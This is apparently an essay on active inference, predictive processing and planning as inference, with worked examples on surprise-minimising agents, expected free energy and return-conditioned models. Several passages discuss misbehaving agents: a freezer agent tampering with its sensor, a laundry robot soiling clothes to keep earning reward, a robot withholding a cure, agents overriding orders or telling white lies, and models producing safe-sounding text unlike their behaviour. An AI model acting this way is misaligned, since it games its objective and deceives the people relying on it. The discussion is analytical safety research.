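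Long horizons are also a problem in emergencies. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, points out that an answer that is right in the long run is no use when a lion is approaching. In standard versions of the theory, the higher levels of the brain receive only an error signal, with no separate signal for reward or need. Klein imagines opening the front door and seeing an elephant. If the error signal carries one bit, the brain learns only that its guess was wrong and must guess again. If the signal is rich enough to give the exact difference between the guess and the elephant, it could also describe the elephant, and the brain might as well have sent that description in the first place. Klein accepts that the trade-off sometimes favours prediction, as in the control of movement. The argument is a good reminder that a theory can describe motivated behaviour correctly and still be wrong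 about the mechanism.

### Useful falsehoods and empty explanations

In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) study the paradox with a simulated agent and trace it to an old assumption in cognitive science that agents need accurate models of the world. If an agent needs only a model that makes it act well, there is no reason to expect that model to become accurate about a dark room. The heat-seeking agent in Buckley's earlier work had such a model. It moved because it falsely believed that temperatures drift towards its target temperature.

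An inaccurate model can make an agent leave a dark room, but not every inaccurate model will. An agent that wrongly expected every place to be dark would have no wish to leave. Somebody or something therefore has to choose a false belief that leads the agent towards what it needs. Even a helpful false belief has the drawback shown in the cold room example, which is that it stays false if the agent can't act on it.

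Sun and Firestone think the replies share a weakness, which they compare to one that Noam Chomsky saw in B. F. Skinner's claim that reinforcement explains all behaviour. Chomsky objected that children imitate car noises and adults play music in private without anyone rewarding them. Skinner said that such people reinforce themselves, and Chomsky answered that this is either false or so elastic that it explains nothing. Sun and Firestone fear that explaining behaviour by people's predictions about themselves has the same problem. One could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds, but no behaviour could count against such an explanation.

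Seth and colleagues answer that the theory is a framework for producing hypotheses, not a hypothesis that could itself be false. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that it makes highly testable claims once one specifies an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations. Sun and Firestone reply that Skinner's notion of reinforcement wasn't falsifiable either, but the claim that it explained everything about people was. The claims that Van de Cruys and colleagues call testable also depend on the initial expectations, which the critics want explained.

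### Agents trained to minimise surprise

Towards the end of the 2012 conversation, Thornton predicted that tests with computer simulations would take over from philosophical debate. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that come close to the creature in the objection. Each agent keeps a running model of the situations it has met since the current episode began, and its reward for reaching a new situation s is the logarithm of the probability that this model gives it:

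reward = log P(s)

The agent gets a higher reward the more familiar its situation is. It gets no points for winning and has no built-in description of a good life. It starts each episode with a fresh model and learns over many episodes how to keep its surroundings familiar.

The researchers chose worlds in which trouble comes even if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, blocks keep falling and fill the board unless the player completes rows to clear them. After training, the agent played almost perfectly and lost no games, matching an agent that had learned from the game's own penalty for losing. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff braced itself against the ground, and another stayed on a pedestal while objects flew at it. Agents that sought novelty did badly. In Tetris they piled up ever more varied heaps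 of blocks, and their humanoids jumped off the cliff.

These results count against the cruder forms of the objection, which assume that minimising surprise can lead only to idleness, because keeping an unstable world predictable takes skill. But they depend on unpredictable situations also happening to be bad for the agent, as with a full Tetris board, which is both unusual and fatal. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in static worlds such an agent may find a trivial way to avoid surprise. To measure how far each game was from being static, they compared the entropy of the situations their agent met with the entropy of those met by an agent acting at random. In one Doom scenario, their agent's entropy score was 43 points lower than the random agent's. In the Atari game *Berzerk* it was only 3 points lower, while a novelty-seeking agent's was 17 points higher. They expected their method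 to do poorly on most Atari games.

Even in unstable worlds, the agents sometimes needed an extra reward for novelty. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies pursue the agent, and a safe room lies beyond doors that move from one episode to the next. Reaching the room means more surprise at first, and the agent didn't explore enough to get there until the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places. With the bonus, it learned to search for the doors and experienced much less surprise later. The humanoid on a treadmill also needed a novelty reward before it could walk well.

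In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) produced something very like the dark room. They put a surprise-minimising agent in a maze where nothing moved, and it learned to stand still. The same kind of agent scored zero in the Atari game *Freeway*, but it learned to catch randomly moving butterflies, because a caught butterfly stops moving. An agent trained to maximise surprise found its way through the maze but left the butterflies alone.

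Researchers have tried to combine the two drives. Fickinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, let two policies take turns at controlling one agent, with one policy seeking surprise and the other reducing it. Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose at the start of each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise. They scored each choice by how far the agent changed the entropy H of its situations, compared with an agent acting at random:

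score = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

The agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and to avoid it in Tetris, and did well at both. In *Freeway* it did slightly better than the agent that only sought surprise.

This score does not measure whether the agent catches butterflies. On a large map with few butterflies, the agent learned to catch nearly all of them. On a crowded map, even a random agent caught many, so the agent learned to dodge them because that made the most difference. In *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest*, skilled and random play produced about the same entropy, so controlling entropy gave little guidance on how to play.

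Berseth and colleagues note that a designer can also change what surprises the agent, and so what it does, by including or leaving out a kind of observation. Thornton made much the same point with the robots and the pink blob.

### Learned or stipulated

An agent leaves the dark room because it predicts something else, such as light or company. If it learned that prediction from experience, other experience can teach it the opposite, as happened behind the jammed door and with the simulated agents that came to prefer obstacles because they met them so often. If experience can't change the prediction, then someone or something has stipulated it. The prediction then works as a goal, because it determines which situations the agent tries to bring about, regardless of how common the evidence suggests they are.

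Berseth and colleagues filled the Tetris agent's model in advance with a board that a user had drawn, either a box or a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its blocks to imitate the drawing. Nothing else in the method changed, so the "prior" that the researchers had typed in worked as an instruction. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) also treats preferences as priors, but in theory. According to the paper, an agent without preferences that minimises free energy (a computable upper limit on surprise) ends up with an accurate fit to its surroundings. The paper presents the dark room problem as solved once planning includes prior preferences, which then determine whether the agent avoids the dark. Humans don't expect to spend long there, though a bat might.

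Van de Cruys and colleagues would object to the choice between learned and stipulated predictions, since on their view some predictions are harder for evidence to change than others, and a prediction can become more or less like a goal over time. This describes well how people take up ambitions and abandon them, but the agent's predictions must still be either learned or stipulated. A long enough stay in the dark will change any prediction that evidence can change, however slowly, so a prediction that never changes has to come from some source other than evidence.

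Natural selection can supply the predictions that serve as an animal's goals, but a designer has to choose them for an artificial agent, and a bad choice creates a different kind of dark room. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the term to any state in which an agent can collect high reward by staying put. Its example is a laundry robot that earns reward by washing dirty clothes and might dirty the clean ones to keep washing.

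## Keeping forecasts and preferences apart in active inference

The designer of an artificial agent has to choose its goal and decide where in the agent to put it. In the cold room example, a separate preference distribution kept the goal from distorting the agent's beliefs. But many papers still describe preferences as a kind of belief, and some proposals for making AI safe depend on treating what people expect as what they want.

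### How the agent plans

Suppose an agent looks after a freezer full of vaccines, which is either cold or too warm. The agent can't sense the temperature directly. It sees a light that should be green when the freezer is cold and red when it is warm, and the light is right 80 percent of the time. At the start, the agent thinks the two states equally likely. Then the light shows red. An active inference agent decides what to do in four steps:

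1. It infers the present state. By Bayes' rule, the red light lowers the probability that the freezer is cold from 0.5 to 0.2.
2. It forecasts what each plan would lead to. If it waits, the freezer stays as it is, and the next light will be green with a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If it runs the compressor, the freezer will be cold with a probability of 0.9, which makes a green light 74 percent likely. It could also leave the compressor off and use a probe that is never wrong, which would show green with a probability of 0.2.
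3. It compares each forecast with its preference distribution, which gives green a probability of 0.8 and red 0.2.
4. It chooses the plan with the lowest **expected free energy**.

With Q for the forecast distribution and C for the preference distribution, the expected free energy G of a plan is:

G = D(Q(o) ‖ C(o)) + Σ Q(s) · H[P(o | s)]

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the forecast and the preferences, which researchers in this field call **risk**. The other term is **ambiguity**. H stands for entropy, or average surprise, so ambiguity measures how unpredictable the observation would be even if the agent knew the state. It is 0.50 for the light and 0 for the probe. Da Costa and colleagues compare the drive to reduce ambiguity to the behaviour of a person who loses their keys at night and looks under the streetlight, because there they could at least see them. (The keys may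 of course be somewhere else.)

The same score can also take this form:

G = − Σ Q(o) · D(Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s)) − Σ Q(o) · ln C(o)

Here Q(s) is the agent's forecast of the state, and Q(s | o) is what it would believe about the state after observing o. The divergence between them, averaged over the possible observations, is the plan's **information gain**. The other sum, Σ Q(o) · ln C(o), is the plan's **pragmatic value**, which is higher the more the agent prefers the observations it expects. The agent subtracts both because a lower score is better.

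| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Information gain | Pragmatic value | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the compressor | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.07 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Use the probe | 0.83 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.33 | 0.83 |
| Wait | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −1.17 | 1.04 |

The agent runs the compressor. If the compressor were broken, the agent would use the probe, although the probe can't cool anything and is less likely than the light to show green. The agent would expect to learn enough from the probe to outweigh the lower chance of seeing green.

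The number of plans grows very quickly as tasks get longer. An agent with four actions that looks ten steps ahead has over a million plans to compare, so programs often search only some of them.

### The crooked scientist

Many papers write P(o) for both the preference distribution and the probability that the agent's world model assigns to an observation. Statisticians call the second the marginal likelihood, or the "evidence" for the model, because data that a model made probable count in its favour.

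Parr and Friston (2018), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, explain pragmatic value using a "crooked scientist" who "designs experiments to confirm prior beliefs", choosing ones that are likely to give the result she wants. An agent that minimises expected free energy behaves partly like her and partly like an honest scientist, who chooses the experiment that will teach her the most, whatever the result.

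This is harmless as a description of planning, because the freezer agent is supposed to bring about a green light. It becomes a problem if the agent also treats its preference for a green light as a reason to believe that the freezer is cold. Parr and Friston encourage this confusion by equating the preference with the evidence for a model.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, show what can follow from using one symbol for both. Let P(s) be the agent's ordinary prior over states and C(s) its preferences over states. Assume that the light works in the same way under both distributions, and that an observation leads to the same conclusion about the state under both:

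P(s | o) = C(s | o)

Bayes' rule turns each side into a product:

P(o | s) · P(s) / P(o) = P(o | s) · C(s) / C(o)

The factor P(o | s) cancels, which leaves P(s) = C(s) · P(o) / C(o). For any given observation, P(o) / C(o) is a constant. Since P(s) and C(s) each sum to one, that constant is 1, so P(s) and C(s) are the same distribution. The agent must therefore start out believing that the world is as it wants it to be. If the freezer agent's preferences assign probability 1 to the freezer being cold, it must start out certain that the freezer is cold, and a red light cannot change that belief.

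Champion and colleagues find this mistake in older derivations, including Parr and Friston's, but not in more recent ones such as those in the 2022 textbook on active inference. However, *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) still uses the older wording, describing preferred outcomes as prior beliefs.

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues use P for both the agent's predictions and its preferences, distinguishing them only by making the predictions depend on a plan. Read literally, this makes the preferences an average of the agent's predictions, weighted by how likely the agent is to follow each plan. The agent would then prefer whatever usually happens to it. This makes some sense in the physics from which they derive the theory, which describes how a system tends to behave, but it poorly describes what someone in a bad situation wants. Champion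 and colleagues accept that preferences and evidence might coincide in a system at steady state, but point out that an agent isn't always in one.

### What an unreliable sensor allows

Champion and colleagues give the two distributions separate names, "forecast" and "target", and then ask whether the different formulas researchers use for expected free energy agree.

The two forms in the freezer example always agree. Another common version measures risk over hidden states instead of observations, so it compares the chance that the freezer will be cold with the chance the agent would like. Champion and colleagues prove that this version never gives a lower score than the other two, and that all three agree if the sensor is perfect. But the proof requires the target to use the same sensor as the forecast, so the agent can only want the readings that its preferred states would produce.

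Let c be the probability that the agent would like the freezer to have of being cold. With a light that is right 80 percent of the time, the matching preference for green is:

C(green) = 0.8c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.6c

Since c must lie between 0 and 1, the agent can prefer green with any probability from 0.2 to 0.8. To prefer it with a probability of 0.99, it would need c to be 1.32 and the preferred probability of a warm freezer to be −0.32, which is meaningless. Champion and colleagues' own example has a sensor that is right 60 percent of the time and an agent that wants one reading with a probability of 0.8, which would require preferred probabilities of 2 and −1 for the two states.

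An agent that has preferences only over readings can still use 0.99, and Champion and colleagues stress that such programs work. Problems arise when a designer gives an agent preferences over both readings and states, or assumes that it will behave the same whichever formula it uses. Champion and colleagues leave open how much the behaviour would differ, but the freezer example gives some idea. If the designer wants the freezer to be cold with a probability of 0.99, the corresponding probability of a green light is 0.794. Running the compressor leaves a 10 percent chance that the vaccines are too warm. The risk of this plan is 0.008 when measured over readings and 0.14, about 17 times as much, when measured over states. The light is so unreliable that the probability of green is only slightly lower for a freezer that is probably cold than for one that is almost certainly cold.

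Preferences over readings can also lead an agent to tamper with its sensor. Even if the freezer is always cold, the light shows red one time in five, so the agent can't make it green 99 percent of the time by cooling the freezer. If the agent can reach the light, it could meet that target by covering the light with green film. A preference over states avoids this, provided the designer knows which state in the agent's model means "cold". Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states mathematically safer, but note that agents built from neural networks learn their own states, which can be hard to interpret. The designer may then have only readings to work with.

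### Does the score follow from the theory?

For perception, active inference uses a single quantity, variational free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise. It equals complexity, which measures how far the agent's beliefs move from its prior, minus accuracy, which measures how well the new beliefs account for its observations. Expected free energy is not simply this quantity averaged over future observations, although its name suggests that.

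Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley showed in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) that expected free energy is not simply variational free energy extended into the future. Complexity, averaged over future observations, is the information gain, because both measure how far the agent's beliefs will move. Variational free energy increases with this movement, whereas expected free energy decreases with it. An agent that minimized variational free energy extended into the future would therefore avoid learning. Even if learning weren't penalized, dropping the information term from the freezer example would give waiting a lower score (1.17) than the probe (1.33), so an agent with a broken compressor would no longer check.

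This weakens Seth and colleagues' reply to the dark room objection, which was that curiosity follows from the mathematics. Curiosity follows from the definition of expected free energy, but that definition doesn't follow from minimising free energy. (Millidge co-wrote both papers.) *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) also notes that the usual formula for expected free energy is not an average of variational free energy. Researchers generally adopt the formula because its terms are easy to interpret, and some surveys give no justification at all.

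*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) offers a repair that adds two kinds of prior to the agent's model: one for the states the agent wants, and "epistemic priors" that favour informative plans. By minimising ordinary free energy in this enlarged model, the agent plans by expected free energy, with an extra penalty for changing its beliefs. The theory again relies on a single quantity, but only because someone has written both the goal and the curiosity into the model. An engineer may not mind this, but it matters more to anyone who hopes the theory itself guarantees that an agent will gather information before it acts.

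### Four versions of the same goal

Torresan and colleagues tested whether it matters how a designer writes a preference distribution. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what their actions did. They planned four moves ahead, and only 6 of the 256 possible plans reached the target.

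Torresan and colleagues trained four kinds of agent, ten of each, for 200 episodes. Each agent had either a hard goal or a soft one that also favoured squares near the target. Its preference distribution either stayed the same throughout or changed at each step to mark out a route. The researchers call this use of intermediate goals "goal shaping".

With hard goals and goal shaping, all ten agents reached the target in every episode from the eighth on. With soft goals and goal shaping, some agents still failed occasionally after learning the task. Without goal shaping, agents learned more slowly and did much worse for a while around episode 50, but in most later episodes at least 60 percent of them succeeded. Among the agents without goal shaping, those with soft goals did slightly better. They were on the target square 15 percent of the time, compared with 14.2 percent for those with hard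 goals. Since the target is four moves away, even a perfect agent could be there for only the last of an episode's five steps, or 20 percent of the time.

But the agents with goal shaping learned less about how the grid worked. They settled on one of the six routes, whereas the agents without goal shaping eventually found all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents that found every route might therefore cope better if something blocked one, though the researchers didn't test this.

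They also found that agents without goal shaping sometimes ranked plans that fail above plans that work. To see why, suppose the preference distribution gives the target a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. If the agent is sure that a move will take it to a wrong square, the risk of that step is 4.6. If it thinks all nine squares are equally likely, the risk is only 1.9, because that forecast is closer to the preferences than a confident forecast of a wrong square. A familiar four-move route that crosses three wrong squares before reaching the target therefore has a total risk of 13.9, while four moves with completely uncertain outcomes have a total risk of 7.6. Goal shaping prevents this by making each square on the route the preferred one when the agent is due to reach it.

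The agents still did fairly well because they chose the action with the highest total probability across all the plans that recommended it, rather than simply following the top-ranked plan. The preference for unfamiliar plans also had a benefit, because agents learned where those plans led by trying them.

Torresan and colleagues think that writing a preference distribution is much like designing a reward function, the rule that scores a reinforcement learning agent's behavior. Soft goals correspond to frequent rewards and hard goals to rare ones. If so, designers using active inference still face the old problem of specifying what they want.

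### The case for explicit preferences

Advocates of active inference think it would make AI systems safer. According to Da Costa and colleagues, the user can write an agent's goals and commitments into its model, and every difference in behaviour between two agents can be traced to a difference between their models. They also think minimising risk makes agents avoid bad outcomes, which would be valuable in applications such as robot-assisted surgery.

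Torresan and colleagues' result gives a reason to doubt this last claim. Suppose one of the wrong squares in the grid is a cliff, so the designer lowers its preferred probability to one in a billion and raises the target's to 0.93. A move that certainly leads to a harmless wrong square still has a risk of 4.6. A move equally likely to lead to any of the nine squares has a risk of 3.7, so the agent prefers it despite the one-in-nine chance of going over the cliff. An expected-utility maximiser with the logarithms of the same probabilities as its utilities would choose the harmless square. The agent chooses differently because the divergence is also lower when the predicted outcome is more uncertain, and here the reduction is large enough to reverse the choice. The designer can correct this by lowering the cliff's preferred probability further, but has to know that this is necessary.

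The case for transparency seems stronger. Wilson and colleagues point out that an inspector can look up an agent's beliefs, preferences and predictions separately, and so work out why it chose a plan. They also argue that as agents gain more control over their surroundings, outside restraints will lose their effect and people will have to govern them through their preferences. They illustrate this with a maze that has cheese in one arm, an electric shock in the other, and a cue that shows which is which. They measure control by how many different results an agent can reliably bring about. The agent has 1 bit of control at the start, 1.58 bits once it has seen the cue, and none once it has entered an arm, because it can't leave. The maze illustrates well how information gives an agent more control, but nobody in it tries to restrain the agent, so we learn little from it about how to govern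 one.

In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) thinks that in a complex environment, a long list of numerical preferences is no easier to understand than the weights of a neural network. Wen proposes having a language model keep an agent's beliefs and preferences as separate sentences that people can read. One sample preference is for solutions that are simple and pass every test. People set the preferences of the agents at the top of a hierarchy, and those agents pass instructions down to the agents below.

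Wen's agents would also judge each plan in words, using both forms of expected free energy, and reconsider until the two judgements agreed. Because the two forms are mathematically equal, this could catch errors of reasoning. It wouldn't catch a false belief that affects both judgements. For example, an agent that wrongly trusted the freezer's light would reach the same wrong answer with both forms. Wen acknowledges that the proposal is untested, and that language models may learn to produce safe-sounding sentences that bear little relation to their behaviour.

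### Fitting another person's model

A more ambitious proposal has the AI system learn its preferences from people. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, want it to infer the world models of the people around it, and then act so that events fit those models. They measure harm to a person by how improbable that person's data d, such as what they see and feel, are under their own world model:

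harm = −ln P(d)

This is the same formula as surprise, and well-being is the negative of surprise. An AI system is aligned with someone to the extent that its behaviour is probable under that person's model. For example, an assistant is aligned if it completes a task as the user intended, but not if it does something unexpected.

As an illustration, they sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The robot's only built-in preference is for people to suffer little harm. They expect it to learn to obey orders, because disobeying people counts as harming them, and to protect itself, because it can't prevent harm if it is destroyed. This remains a sketch because active inference agents can't yet learn the models of others who see the world differently.

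Making people's expectations come true does not always help them. A woman who has had chronic pain for years might think there is a 90 percent chance that she will be in pain tomorrow. If harm is measured as −ln P, where P is the probability she gives an outcome, another day of pain does her 0.1 units of harm, while a day without pain does 2.3. A robot that minimised this measure would withhold a cure. It could also improve its score by convincing her that pain is even more likely.

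Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues would answer that P is not a forecast in this sense, because in active inference a person's world model describes how things should be from that person's point of view. If P contains the woman's preferences instead of her forecast, the cure does her good. But they also claim that learning someone's world model is enough to know how to be aligned with them. That works only if the robot can tell which of the woman's expectations are wishes. It may not be able to tell from her behaviour, since a person who has given up looking for a cure acts much like one who doesn't want it.

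They also acknowledge other limits. A rock at rest fits a person's model of the world perfectly, but it isn't helping that person. A benevolent agent might tell white lies. It might also override people's explicit orders when it judges that they would be better off, so they suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand people well enough.

### Goals inside a learned model

In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit offers a best guess at how human motivation works, in which it is "hardly possible to disentangle" beliefs and motivations. Parts of the brain track things such as hunger or social status and "predict" that these will be at a desirable level. These parts have no direct access to the world and depend on many layers of learned predictions, so what a person wants depends on what they believe. Kulveit describes how someone whose model strongly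 predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring them about, because this reduces prediction error.

A commenter on the essay objected that this problem isn't specific to active inference, since ordinary decision theory has it too and some versions of active inference plan exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would. Kulveit replied that he was 0.6 confident in active inference as a basic design of the mind, but only 0.1 confident that Friston's account of goals is complete. His boldest prediction was that people are biased towards actions that prove their models right, even when those actions harm them.

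The commenter thought people might do this to impress others, and suggested testing animals that don't live in groups. An animal would push an object towards a target while receiving false, then accurate, information about the object's location. If the animal wanted to confirm its earlier belief, it might first push the object to where it had believed the object was. But it might also do this because it knew the way to the target from there, so the result would be hard to interpret.

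An artificial agent has an advantage over the brain, because its designer can store its preferences separately from its forecasts. But if the agent learns its own world model, that model still determines what the preferences refer to. Kulveit warns that there may be no well-defined way to extend a person's values beyond the situations their model covers. Suppose the freezer agent prefers the state "cold", and later learns to distinguish a freezer that stayed cold all night from one that thawed and froze again. Both are cold, so its old preference applies equally to both, even though the vaccines are safe only in the freezer that never thawed.

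## How assuming success distorts beliefs

An active inference agent can keep its forecasts accurate by storing its preferences in a separate distribution. An agent that plans by conditioning on success also has a separate goal, but it chooses its actions by assuming it has reached the goal, as in the heater example. This works when the result depends mainly on what the agent does, but when luck matters too, the agent may infer that it will be lucky.

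### Choosing actions by assuming success

Researchers call this approach **control as inference**. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains how to build such an agent. The designer starts with a world model and a reward r for each state and action. The designer then adds a variable for every time step that means "this went well", with a probability that rises exponentially with the reward:

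P(success | s, a) = exp r(s, a)

A probability can't be more than 1, so this formula works only if every reward is zero or less. The designer can ensure this by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward, which doesn't affect the agent's choices.

The agent assumes success at every step and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each sequence of states and actions:

P(sequence | success) ∝ P(sequence) · exp(total reward)

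P(sequence) is the probability the world model assigns to the sequence if the agent acts at random. The agent decides what to do by looking at which actions are common in the sequences that now have a high probability.

If each action can have only one result, every possible sequence of a given length starts out equally probable. Only the total reward then changes a sequence's probability, and each extra point of reward makes it 2.7 times as likely. The agent mostly chooses actions with high rewards but still tries others now and then, which Levine considers useful for exploration. Engineers can also plan with the many inference methods that statisticians have developed.

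### An agent that expects to win

Now suppose that the agent must choose between a safe act that pays 1 and a gamble that pays 3 with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays only 0.6 on average. Before assuming success, the agent considers itself equally likely to choose either. The averages of exp r for the two acts are:

safe act: e¹ = 2.72

gamble: 0.2 × e³ + 0.8 × e⁰ = 4.02 + 0.80 = 4.82

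(Subtracting 3 from every payoff, to keep the probabilities below 1, would shrink both numbers by the same factor.) Bayes' rule then gives:

P(gamble | success) = 4.82 / (4.82 + 2.72) = 0.64

P(win | gamble, success) = 4.02 / 4.82 = 0.83

After assuming success, the agent gambles 64 percent of the time and thinks that a gamble will win 83 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. Success is evidence about everything that could have contributed to it, which here includes both the agent's action and luck. Bayes' rule therefore revises the agent's beliefs about both, even though the agent controls only its action.

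In effect, the agent ranks each act by this value:

value = ln Σ P(o | a) · exp r(o)

The agent values the safe act at 1 and the gamble at 1.57, so it prefers the gamble. Levine attributes the gamble's high value to the agent planning as if it could change how the world works, subject to a penalty that grows with the size of the change. If the gamble won 83 percent of the time instead of 20, its average reward would be 2.50. The penalty for that change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of odds, which is 0.93. Subtracting it leaves 1.57.

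The same distortion can make an agent overlook possible disasters. Suppose an act yields 1.5 with a probability of 0.99 and otherwise loses 1,000, for an average loss of 8.5. The formula values it at 1.49, so the agent prefers it to the safe act. The value would still be 1.49 if the loss were only 10, because an agent that assumes things went well gives almost no weight to cases where they didn't.

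Assuming success can also change what the agent believes about the present. After it saw a red light, the freezer agent thought there was a 20 percent chance that the freezer was cold. If it plans to wait and assumes the vaccines will be fine, it must conclude that the freezer is already cold.

The gambling agent ranks acts exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would if its utility were the exponential of the payoff, so a liking for risk could explain its choices without any false beliefs. But a liking for risk doesn't explain the 83 percent figure, and the agent would borrow too much if it used that figure to decide how much to borrow against its winnings.

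### Holding the world fixed

Levine's repair is to keep the starting state and the effects of each action as the world model describes them, and let the assumption of success change only the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent then ranks an act by its average payoff, which is 1 for the safe act and 0.6 for the gamble:

P(safe act) = e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.6) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.82) = 0.60

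The repaired agent now chooses the safe act 60 percent of the time and still believes the gamble wins 20 percent of the time. It gambles the other 40 percent of the time only because this method keeps some randomness in its actions. If the designer multiplies all the payoffs by ten, the repaired agent chooses the safe act 98 percent of the time, whereas the original agent becomes almost certain to gamble.

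The repair has a drawback, which Levine acknowledges by calling it "perhaps a bit unsatisfying". In the original method, the goal was just another observation, which the agent could process by the same rule as a thermometer reading. In the repaired method, the agent would still learn about its odds from a real win but must not learn about them from an assumed one. Bayes' rule does not distinguish what the agent chooses from what happens by chance, so someone has to specify which parts of the model the agent controls. Levine shows that the result is still a form of approximate inference, in which the agent gets as close as it can to the success-conditioned distribution by changing only its policy.

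*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2024) shows that some common kinds of inference give the same answer as planning when each action has only one possible result, but not when chance is involved. One of these methods chooses the best fixed list of actions in advance, so when results are uncertain it does worse than an agent that can react to what happens.

Active inference planners need a similar correction. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* adds "epistemic priors" to an agent's model so that the agent seeks information, and acknowledges that assuming success makes agents too optimistic. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) prove that epistemic priors alone don't produce proper planning. An agent with them can still count on lucky events that its policy can't bring about. Nuijten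 and colleagues therefore add a correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which penalises plans that rely on luck. In three grid worlds, agents with both the correction and the epistemic priors did better than agents that lacked either.

Another approach avoids assuming success by giving the agent no success variable to condition on. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) treats the whole policy as the unknown to infer and assigns higher probability to policies with higher average return, so a single lucky run does not make a policy more probable.

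### Two places to put a goal

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) finds that the two frameworks differ mainly in where they put the goal. Control as inference leaves the world model unchanged and adds a success variable. The version of active inference they study biases the model itself instead of adding a variable, so that the model "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled". They describe this as contaminating a model that would otherwise be truthful.

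An agent can also have its bias in P(o | s), the part of the model that links states to observations. The mathematics of this agent exactly matches that of control as inference in a world the agent can see completely, which shows how close the frameworks are. But this agent uses its observations to represent how good a state is, so it can no longer use them to learn what that state looks like.

Expected free energy makes an active inference agent explore by looking for information, while an agent that uses control as inference explores only by varying its actions at random.

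The apparent advantage of control as inference for keeping beliefs accurate depends on an assumption Millidge and colleagues make, that the agent can change the world only through its actions. This is Levine's repair, and they note that without it, agents typically seek risk. The gambling agent had a completely accurate world model and still overestimated its luck because it assumed success. And an active inference agent with a separate preference distribution doesn't need a biased model. In both frameworks, whether the agent's beliefs are distorted depends on which of its calculations use the goal.

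### Asking a model for a high score

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied conditioning on success to a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. They trained it on recordings of agents at work, labelled with the return, the total reward still to come. The user specifies a high return, and the model predicts the action that would go with it. The model matched or beat the leading methods for learning from recordings on Atari games and several other tasks, and Chen and colleagues wrote that it "simply outputs the optimal actions".

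The transformer itself may not have mattered much. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much smaller network that also conditioned on returns matched its performance on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, pointed out that the usual tests involve little or no chance. They built a small gambling task with a safe action that always pays 1, and two risky ones. One of the risky actions pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If the recorded agent chose at random, a third of the recordings with a return of 1 contain this gamble, and the rest contain the safe action. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time:

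(1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17

More data can't help, because the model has correctly learned which actions tend to accompany a high return in the data, and those aren't always the actions with the best average return. In the experiment, Paster and colleagues tried adjusting the return they requested from a Decision Transformer, but the best average return they could get was −0.02, when 1 was possible.

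They found the same weakness in harder games. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the Decision Transformer won at most 57 percent of its games, and increasing its training data from 250,000 frames to 5 million made no difference. They also tested Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes failed to use the right-hand column. Many of the recordings came from a player that always dropped its pieces there, and its wins made a poor strategy look good.

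Paster and colleagues proved that a model can reliably deliver a requested outcome if and only if learning that the outcome occurred wouldn't change the probabilities of what the environment does. The gamble doesn't meet this condition, because learning of a success raises the chance of a win from 20 to 83 percent.

Their solution, called ESPER, has three steps:

1. It sorts the recordings into groups in such a way that knowing a recording's group doesn't help to predict what the environment will do next.
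2. It calculates the average return of each group.
3. It trains the model to predict actions from these averages instead of from the returns in individual recordings.

In the example with the 20 percent gamble, ESPER could put all the safe acts in one group, with an average of 1, and all the gambles in another, with an average of 0.6. A model asked for an average of 1 would then choose the safe act. ESPER scored a perfect 1 on the gambling task, 0.99 in Connect Four and 0.81 in 2048. But it requires a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training can be unstable.

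A high return can also come from a weak opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) discusses an earlier method that replaces the recorded return with the return the agent would get against the strongest opponent. That figure is accurate only if each pair of moves always leads to the same result, so the paper's own method, CART, adds an estimate that accounts for chance.

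According to *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025), even when chance plays no role, standard versions of these models can do no better than the best recording in their data, because they don't learn to combine the good start of one recording with the good ending of another.

### When imitating success is safe

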